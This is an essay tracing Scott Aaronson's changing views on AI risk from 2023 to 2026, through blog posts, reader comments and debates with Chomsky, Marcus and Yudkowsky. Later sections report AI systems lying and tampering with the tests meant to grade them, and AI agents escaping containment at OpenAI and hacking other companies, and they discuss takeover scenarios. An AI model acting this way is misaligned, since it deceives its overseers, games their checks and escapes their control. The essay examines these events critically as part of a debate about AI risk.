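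Aaronson made his fullest case for the technology in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). Microsoft had just released a chatbot, built on GPT and known internally as Sydney, which told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and kept returning to the subject. Aaronson noticed that the ethics and alignment camps were converging on a demand to shut down generative AI. He found the alignment camp's position consistent, since it held that GPT was dangerous precisely because it worked so well. He had more trouble with people who called GPT a defective product with no common sense and also found it terrifying. He suspected that they held ordinary users in contempt and expected them to believe a machine that experts knew not to trust.

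Aaronson's main reason for keeping GPT was curiosity, because for the first time something other than a human being could hold an intelligent conversation. He said he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, though 100 million people had signed up for it. He thought wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached perhaps 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

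He also warned that if safety advocates called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening to them. He wanted to keep such language for cases where someone was actually hurt, or where a model had helped with propaganda, cheating or fraud. This is the strongest argument in the post, and people in either camp could accept it.

The death count is a much weaker argument. Aaronson made it less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and deaths are a poor measure of the harms the ethics critics complained about, since a program can screen job applicants unfairly without killing anyone. The first commenter under the post asked about people's livelihoods, which were not on Aaronson's short list of the worst harms so far (cheating on term papers, emotional distress and future shock).

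Some critics asked who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release systems like GPT. Aaronson replied that one could ask the same about the people who introduced the printing press, electric power and cars. But governments later regulated electricity and cars heavily, so the comparison is a better argument for releasing GPT than for leaving the companies unregulated.

### Chomsky, Marcus and the Wright brothers

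Two weeks later, in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an opinion piece for *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) granted that chatbots were marvels of machine learning but denied that they were anything like human intelligence. Noam Chomsky, an influential linguist, cared mainly about what chatbots could teach science. In an email to Marcus, he argued that language models do as well, or as badly, on languages that no human could acquire as on those we speak. They therefore cannot explain why human languages are the way they are, just as a theory of physics explains nothing if it cannot distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

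Aaronson answered within two days in a blog post titled *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. Downes (2023), in a notice of the post under the same title, quotes Aaronson as saying that he probably didn't need to spend energy refuting people who thought language models "a laughable fad", just as he wouldn't have needed to refute people who said the same of the World Wide Web in 1993. Downes agreed and went further, arguing that ChatGPT's success showed that a learner does not need the innate rules Chomsky had always insisted on.

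In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus replied that Aaronson's essay was itself "self-certain, hostile, and smug," the words Aaronson had used for the skeptics. Marcus also pointed out that Aaronson had wrongly treated Chomsky as the leader of a failed effort to build talking machines. Chomsky had spent his career studying how people acquire language, and Aaronson had to add a correction. The mistake mattered because it turned a dispute about science into one about engineering, which Aaronson was bound to win.

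Marcus also made a claim about ability. He thought that a correct answer does not show understanding, because even a broken clock is right twice a day. A model called Minerva could do arithmetic with two-digit numbers but failed completely at multiplying four-digit ones, which suggested to him that it was matching stored examples and had not learned what multiplication is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was not persuaded by arguments from errors. ChatGPT had said that the rear left side of a cat has four legs, but so had a young man with a learning disability who got by quite well in the world. Hinton asked whether anyone would conclude that the man understood nothing.

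The skeptics disagreed with one another. Bender attacked Chomsky's article too, and Marcus criticised her for it because he thought she agreed with Chomsky that language models merely parrot their inputs.

Aaronson treated the two charges as one in *On overexcitable children*, a satire he posted later that March. In it, the Wright brothers are circling a cornfield in their aeroplane, and some farm children run over to look. Their parents say nobody should be impressed, because the machine only "seems-to-fly" and does nothing to explain how birds fly. They also say that its makers are greedy and keep the details secret, that it will mostly be good for espionage and dropping bombs, and that only the rich will have access.

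A reader called Fred the Robot told Aaronson it was unfair to mix complaints about secrecy with denials that the technology works. Fred was right, because an aeroplane can fly well and still belong to secretive people, and air forces did later drop many bombs. Aaronson answered that satire was the only way to stay sane when credentialed experts kept telling him to reject what he could see.

Aaronson had good evidence for the AI progress he could see. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

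### Can a useless machine be dangerous?

In *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson used the letter asking for a pause to answer a commenter who kept calling GPT a hoax. He argued that if language models are parrots and always will be, they are unlikely to plan to take over the world or to help anyone else plan it. A pause would then only delay the day when everyone found out that the models were useless.

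This argument works against anyone who calls GPT worthless and wants to pause it for fear of a takeover, but not against Bender and Gebru, who had criticised the letter and were worried about other things. Several readers made the same point. One observed that people have always wasted resources on things that do not work, such as rain dances and Ponzi schemes. Aaronson replied that this view assumed that "most people are complete morons" whom the government must protect from themselves. Tim McCormack then gave two examples that did not require that assumption: fake articles were already clogging search results, and scammers were using AI to imitate voices. Seth Finkelstein added that "dangerous" does not only mean Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

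Aaronson had a decent answer to McCormack, since he had spent the year on ways to tell bots from humans. He did less well with a reader, Venkat, who thought OpenAI was exaggerating its products' importance while disclosing less and less about them, and that both helped it gather power. Venkat also asked who would condemn Aaronson for refusing to work with the company. Aaronson answered only that question, saying people might call him a dunce who was blind to the biggest technology of his time.

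By February 2024, Aaronson was mocking dismissals of AI as the "religion of Justaism". In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in Florida, he described its followers as saying that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" gigantic autocomplete or "justa" stochastic parrot. From this, he said, they conclude that the idea of an AI takeover is only a science-fiction fantasy or a cynical attempt to distract people from near-term harms.

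Aaronson was right that the conclusion does not follow, because a machine that only seems to think could still change civilisation. But the worry about distraction did not depend on that argument. Politicians and newspapers have limited time for AI, however clever it is, and they can spend too much of that time on the wrong problem.

Aaronson also complained that skeptics kept moving the goalposts, from chess to Go and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad. He proposed, as a testable rule, that AI of the current kind would match the best humans within years at any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from. He had bet a friend, Ernest Davis, $100 that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026, and AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. He added that such contests might not cover everything people care about.

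### The exchange of May 2025

The two sides argued most directly in the comments on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson's post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Paul Topping wrote that he wished society would pay more attention to today's AI concerns. He thought talk of a takeover used up time and made the whole subject sound like science fiction, so people took the real problems less seriously. He suspected that some AI enthusiasts promoted doomsday stories to distract from the bad things they were doing. He also thought the stories left out tools for controlling AI that people might invent in the meantime, much as a forecast of an asteroid strike in 100 years might assume no progress in deflecting asteroids.

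Aaronson replied by imitating "reasonable people in 2015", who wished society would worry about biases in Facebook's recommendation algorithm, and not about scenarios they considered ridiculous, in which AI passed the Turing test, wrote term papers, solved Olympiad problems and put millions of people out of work. "And now here we are", he wrote, and asked whether people should keep repeating the same talking points no matter what happened in the world.

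Topping denied that most of this had happened. He thought an expert could unmask any chatbot in under a minute, and he doubted that millions would lose their jobs soon. His own example of a serious problem was that AI companies used people's writing and art without paying royalties.

A commenter called matt then made the better objection that the reasonable people of 2015 had been right, even though the predictions they laughed at came true. He argued that nobody had achieved anything significant in alignment with the ten-year head start, because most useful work requires an actual AI to study. He added that convincing the public that such machines were only ten years away would at most have made them arrive sooner.

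Aaronson began his answer with "Yes, absolutely". He had asked Yudkowsky's circle in 2008 what they wanted him to do, and he still thought it had been the right question. He even strengthened matt's case by adding that Yudkowsky had arguably sped up what he was warning against. Yudkowsky had drawn the attention of people like Elon Musk and Google's founders to the prospect of human-level AI, and so had arguably played a direct part in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. But Aaronson thought the situation had changed, because the requests were now for safety and transparency rules and more alignment research, and anyone could see how those might help.

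Aaronson's concrete example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. It would have required AI companies to disclose their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and guard their models against theft, and made developers of the most expensive models liable for damage. Another commenter, Nick Drozd, reminded him that he had once described the bill as doing "remarkably little". Aaronson said it would have been a first step. The bill would have done nothing about Topping's royalties, but it would have been some use against reckless companies whether one feared extinction or more ordinary damage, which weakens the idea that the two causes must compete.

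The example of Facebook fits Aaronson's argument badly, because the people in his parody may have been worrying about something important. A reader called Leo pointed out that fixing Facebook's algorithm in 2015 might have made a large difference to the world. In March 2023, Aaronson had written that Donald Trump might never have won in 2016 without that algorithm, and that there was a plausible case that AI had already brought down American democracy.

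When Jon Awbrey made a cruder version of the charge, calling fear of AI the perfect distraction for geeks that hid the corporate machine behind the screen, Aaronson lost patience and threatened long bans for anyone who asserted such things without evidence. It was fair to ask for evidence of a plot, but a company can benefit from sounding dangerously powerful even if nobody planned it, and Aaronson did not address that possibility.

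### The parrots and the Riemann hypothesis

Meanwhile, the claim that language models could do very little was becoming hard to defend. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 report in which Aaronson described using GPT-5 in his own research on quantum complexity. Its first attempt at a problem was wrong, but after he explained why and they went a few more rounds, it gave him something useful, as a graduate student might have. He also said that it almost certainly could not write a whole paper that was both correct and good. This account is more careful than one would expect from his critics' charge of hype.

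On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines long, written in code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was making fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", but many people on social media missed the joke and scolded him for insulting the models.

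Four days later, after AI had settled another great problem in his own field, he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that "boatloads of morons" would deny it. He said he would listen to experts who found a real technical flaw, but "my patience for arguing with the flat-earthers is at an end."

Aaronson's impatience is justified on the question of ability, where Marcus's example of four-digit multiplication now looks very dated. Marcus's complaint about reliability holds up better. A model can make many mistakes on the way to a sound proof because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, but a lawyer or a nurse who relies on a chatbot has no such checker. Chomsky's main claim also stands, since a proof about prime numbers is not evidence about how children learn to talk.

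The proofs are no answer to the complaints about bias, labour, copyright or power. A model that can do new mathematics may still treat job applicants unfairly, and the people whose writing it was trained on are no better paid. The proofs strengthen the critics' case on labour and power, because a machine that outdoes the best mathematicians could put far more people out of work, and give its owners far more influence, than a mere parrot could.

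## The charge of complacency and Aaronson's change of mind, 2023 to 2026

People who expected AI to wipe out humanity agreed with Aaronson that it was becoming very capable, but complained that this didn't frighten him. The argument was most intense in early 2023, over the 2% risk of catastrophe that Aaronson had said he might accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this figure his "Faust parameter". Some readers mistook it for a forecast, and Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the probability was only 2%.

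A Faust parameter is the highest risk someone would accept, while a forecast is an estimate of the actual risk. Someone willing to accept a 2% risk should take the bargain if the actual risk is 1% and refuse it if the actual risk is 20%. Aaronson reported that Mowshowitz, who was much closer to Yudkowsky's view, thought a Faust parameter of 2% was fine or even low. Mowshowitz objected only to the idea that the actual risk was anywhere near that small.

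Tom Bouely, a reader of the blog, thought that accepting such a risk at all was insane, and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. This makes the bet better than the one he first described, because it offers medical benefits as well as satisfying curiosity. But as Bouely had pointed out, it would also put everyone else's children at risk.

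### What the 2% measured

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, though he warned that his forecast might rest on made-up numbers. He thought an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century was much more likely, and had thought so before modern AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and collapsing ecosystems. He expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, since it would soon be involved in everything, but he thought the survivors would still be able to argue about how much AI was to blame.

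The 2% therefore left out disasters with survivors and those in which AI was only one of several causes. Aaronson gave a similar or higher probability to the AI race playing a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with AI research, "with extreme caution". When a commenter asked what that meant, he said his extreme caution might look like reckless abandon to Yudkowsky, but he hoped it would at least match Paul Christiano's ordinary caution.

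Comparing those two chances makes sense if the choice is between building advanced AI and never building it. But Aaronson's comparison doesn't address the many people who wanted to slow down and build it later with better safety methods, hoping to keep most of the chance of rescue while avoiding much of the risk.

Aaronson had reasons for an estimate as low as 2%. He thought AI might remain a set of tools that could no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. He also thought it plausible that systems trained on human work would never surpass human experts. If he gave a 20% chance to superhuman agents with purposes of their own, an overall risk of 2% would imply a 10% chance that such agents, if they arose, would wipe us out. If he gave them a 50% chance, it would imply 4%.

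A commenter called dankane asked how Aaronson could be so sure that such agents would turn out well. Aaronson said he wasn't sure. His uncertain analogies with human beings only lowered his estimate of the risk to the point where he couldn't compare it with the chance that AI would save the world. dankane answered that this might justify thinking AI more likely to save the world than to ruin it, but didn't come close to justifying 98% confidence. That criticism was right, because someone who claims to know very little about future AI, as Aaronson did, doesn't know enough to arrive at a probability of 2%.

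### The bully and the alien

Aaronson called his main answer emotional. He restated the case for doom in words a medieval peasant could follow: an alien may soon be much cleverer than we are, its friendliness may be a trick, and unless we can shackle it, we should destroy it first. This reminded him of high-school bullies who stuff nerds into lockers, of Mao and Pol Pot, and of antisemites through the ages. He had spent his life opposing such people, and now he was being asked to join them against an AI that had not yet harmed anyone. He did not know whom he would support in a war between humans and a superintelligence, and he wanted to hear the alien's side first.

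The comparison explains how Aaronson felt, but it can't show that the fear is mistaken. Bullies are wrong about nerds because nerds are not going to kill them, but whether a superintelligence would kill us is in dispute.

dankane also thought that declining to create a dangerous mind was very different from attacking one that already exists. Aaronson agreed that preventing nerds from being born was less bad than killing them, but said both seemed bad, and brought up forced sterilisation. dankane replied that a better comparison was a couple deciding not to have children. Aaronson later told another reader that every person and every company should have the right not to create a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's supporters wanted to stop *other* people from creating one, though, and that is where Aaronson's dislike of bullies mattered most.

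### Do clever minds acquire better goals?

Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The usual example is a machine far cleverer than Einstein that cares only about making paperclips. Aaronson accepted that such a machine could exist but doubted that anyone was likely to build one. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one takes you no distance along the other. If the angle is slightly smaller, it takes you a little way, and Aaronson thought greater intelligence similarly tended to bring somewhat better goals.

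Aaronson cited the history of education as evidence, crediting it with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He argued that a paperclip maximiser would have to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own goal. He thought this was possible but difficult.

He also called the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the cleverer people. He wrote that most of the professors who became Nazis were mediocrities who resented better colleagues.

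Readers offered counterexamples. Bouely named Fritz Haber, the great chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and the rocket engineers who used concentration-camp labour. Another reader, Noah, noted that the Red Army did by far the largest share of the fighting against the Nazis, for a dictator who purged intellectuals. Aaronson answered that the good side still had better scientists. He also thought that kindliness had nothing to do with intelligence, but that the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations did.

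Many of the scientists who worked for the Allies had fled because the Nazis persecuted Jews. So even if one accepts Aaronson's account of the war, it shows that Germany lost their talents by driving them out, and is little evidence that being clever had made them good.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that all of Aaronson's evidence came from human beings, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. Education may improve people's goals because it works on dispositions they already have, such as sympathy, and an AI might lack them. He thought that minds with different starting goals could still have different goals after reflection, so his argument did not assume that a paperclip maximiser never reflects on itself. A person deciding whether to be kinder considers partly how much other people matter, whereas a paperclip maximiser would consider how many paperclips would result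 and might reasonably decide not to change.

A commenter called Christopher made a similar point about machine learning. He argued that human beings and ChatGPT both like morality because evolution and training, respectively, built it into what they find rewarding. On this view, more intelligence gives a mind a better grasp of whatever it already finds rewarding, so a more intelligent paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips.

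Aaronson replied that he was talking about the minds people were likely to build. He expected these to resemble GPT, which learns about the world and how to behave in it together, rather than starting with one fixed goal. This was a good point about how language models work, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed. Barak added that existing AI did nothing perfectly, so it was unlikely to deceive perfectly. But a mind without a single goal isn't necessarily safe. A reader recalled the Martians in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who might blow up the Earth for more or less aesthetic reasons.

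Aaronson told Yudkowsky that of course his own evidence came from humans, since he was only introspecting and blogging, not proving theorems or running experiments. He was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AI by sitting and thinking. That is a fair reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confident predictions, but it is equally a reason to doubt Aaronson's hope that learning would improve a machine's goals.

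### From the pause letter to the book

When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, Aaronson asked for a coherent reason to stop, though he had already granted that Yudkowsky's camp had one. He opposed the doomers less that spring than his reputation suggests. When a podcast host titled an interview with him "Against AI Doomerism", he noted in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were a bit more complicated. One of his readers wrote that Yudkowsky's certainty made him hard to take seriously. Aaronson answered that Yudkowsky could be arrogant, wildly overconfident and bad for his own cause, and still deserve eternal credit for seeing the importance of alignment decades before most people did.

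Another reader dismissed extinction by AI as having "measure zero", meaning a negligible probability, because nothing like it had ever happened. Aaronson replied that you can always say there is no evidence for a new danger if you define it narrowly enough. People had said the same about heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, although they knew that birds could fly. He added that cleverer species had already displaced less clever ones, and that AI could already write code and deceive people. Since extinction could happen at most once, he took no comfort from the fact that it hadn't happened yet. He called for "radical uncertainty" and urgent research, which is in tension with the 2% estimate he had published only weeks before.

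In May 2025, Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with the tests meant to grade them, as Yudkowsky had warned they would, and that AI companies were racing one another and dropping earlier safety promises. He thought that even someone who agreed with only a quarter of the book should conclude that governments needed to be more cautious, and that citizens should press them if they were not. He said it would have been better if he had reached this position sooner, without needing reality "to bonk me over the head".

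He still had doubts about the book's ending, in which an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases tiny self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth within hours or days. He suspected there were practical bottlenecks that nobody had fully accounted for.

He also still doubted that intelligence and goals were independent in practice. One reader argued that the orthogonality thesis was false because making paperclips and curing disease both require industry and science. Aaronson replied that this instead supports another of the doomers' beliefs, instrumental convergence, the idea that minds with very different goals will want many of the same means. Orthogonality, he said, concerns the goals themselves, such as whether having a PhD makes someone less likely to become a Nazi. He called this a huge question without an obvious answer, and was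 due to debate it with Soares the next day at LessOnline, a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley.

Kokotajlo, who had argued with Aaronson about Reform alignment in 2022, wrote "Well said Scott!" under the post. Other readers asked what more cautious governments would do. When Aaronson named SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, a reader called Julian objected that companies could easily write plausible safety plans that changed nothing, and that making them liable for damage did not align anything. Another reader, Del, cited the word "anyone" in the book's title and argued that if one reckless developer anywhere was enough to kill everybody, a law in California or even the whole United States could not remove the danger. Del added that the world had failed to agree even about climate change, which is far better understood.

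These objections show that Aaronson's remedy was much smaller than the danger described in the book. A disclosure law can still be a useful first step, because it helps outsiders learn when something has gone wrong, and by then Aaronson believed that only dramatic evidence would ever slow the companies down.

### September 2026

Some of that evidence arrived the following year. *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), an anniversary essay about the book, recounts how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not tell the public until the end of July. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The 166-page proof establishes that a fluid whose flow starts out smooth can break down into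 infinities within a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it.

Aaronson responded on 15 September with *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalled that in 2006, sceptical computer scientists used to say a superintelligence would not burst out of some hacker's basement without warning. They said the time to panic would be when agents escaped from containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Clay problems. Aaronson wrote that he now held the same position, updated for what had happened since, and expressed it as a long scream of capital A's.

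This argument is a very effective challenge to his fellow sceptics, because anyone who named those warning signs in advance now has to be alarmed or explain why not. But it doesn't measure the danger. A proof about fluids shows how capable an AI is but not what its goals are, and neither event is the rising danger score that Aaronson had told Filan he would need to see.

The escaped agents have more to do with his old argument about goals. They were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including moral philosophy, and still broke into other people's computers, so knowing about ethics evidently did not make them behave well. But according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who draw on an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the agents also debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices. That sounds more like the minds with many shifting goals that Aaronson had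 predicted than like a single-minded maker of paperclips, though he seems to have been wrong to find such minds reassuring.

In the same post, Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky "was *right*" about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it". He said he would ask himself why for the rest of his life. He also gave up any claim that the matter was distant, saying that the Singularity, the runaway transformation of the world by AI, had already started, though very unevenly. He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he no longer expected that anyone would ever need him to prove another theorem.

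Aaronson wrote of "enormous uncertainty about what the rest of our lives will look like", and said it would mostly depend on whether people succeeded at directing AI towards human flourishing. He did not concede that everyone was going to die. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." Someone can agree that AI is the century's greatest challenge and still think that claim is too strong. Admitting an error about the challenge also doesn't mean giving up the 2023 argument that learning can improve a mind's goals.

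Aaronson defended his late change of mind with a joke. People sometimes asked how he, a Jew, could get along with evangelical Christians in Texas, who believe that Jews must accept Christ when he returns or burn in hell. Aaronson would answer that it was a great deal if he only had to accept Christ *after* Christ had come back. He wrote that, similarly, people no longer had to believe in arguments about AI, "only in the front-page news".

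Aaronson followed his old rule of trusting theory or data over speculation, and he got his warning in time to change his mind. Anyone who waits for data about a danger will recognise it later than someone who guesses correctly, but will also avoid worrying about dangers that never arrive, which is why the rule had seemed so sensible in 2008. Yudkowsky's central claim, however, is that with superintelligence everyone may be dead by the time there is proof of the danger.

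### After the concession

Aaronson's work had been moving the same way for some time. After his time at OpenAI, he received a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to build a group of students and postdocs at Austin. He wrote in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that the group would study some of the same topics as before, such as how to interpret neural networks, and would also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. By April 2026, he was calling alignment an "urgent quest" in the abstract of a talk at the University of Southern California (Aaronson, 2026, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*). That autumn he announced a new course on alignment theory.

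In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, rejected this complaint, arguing that anyone may try to solve an open problem and that a ban would be unenforceable because everyone with a subscription would soon have these abilities. But he considered pacing AI progress, working out alignment and preventing a catastrophe for civilization far more important, and he wanted mathematicians and theorists to "hold the AI companies' feet to the fire" on these issues.

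In 2023, Aaronson had used the point that AI abilities spread to explain why OpenAI would do little good by holding back. This is a stronger objection to stopping people from using existing models than to slowing the development of new ones, because development takes money and computing power that few companies have. A plan to pace development would still have to cover the rivals he once said would not wait, and a general call for pressure on the companies does not include a way to do that.

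In November, when Aaronson's wife was talking about a water leak, he told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak. Four days after publishing that exchange, he raised his confidence in P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of his field, from 95% to 96%. He gave no percentage for where the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end, but said he would pray for a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.
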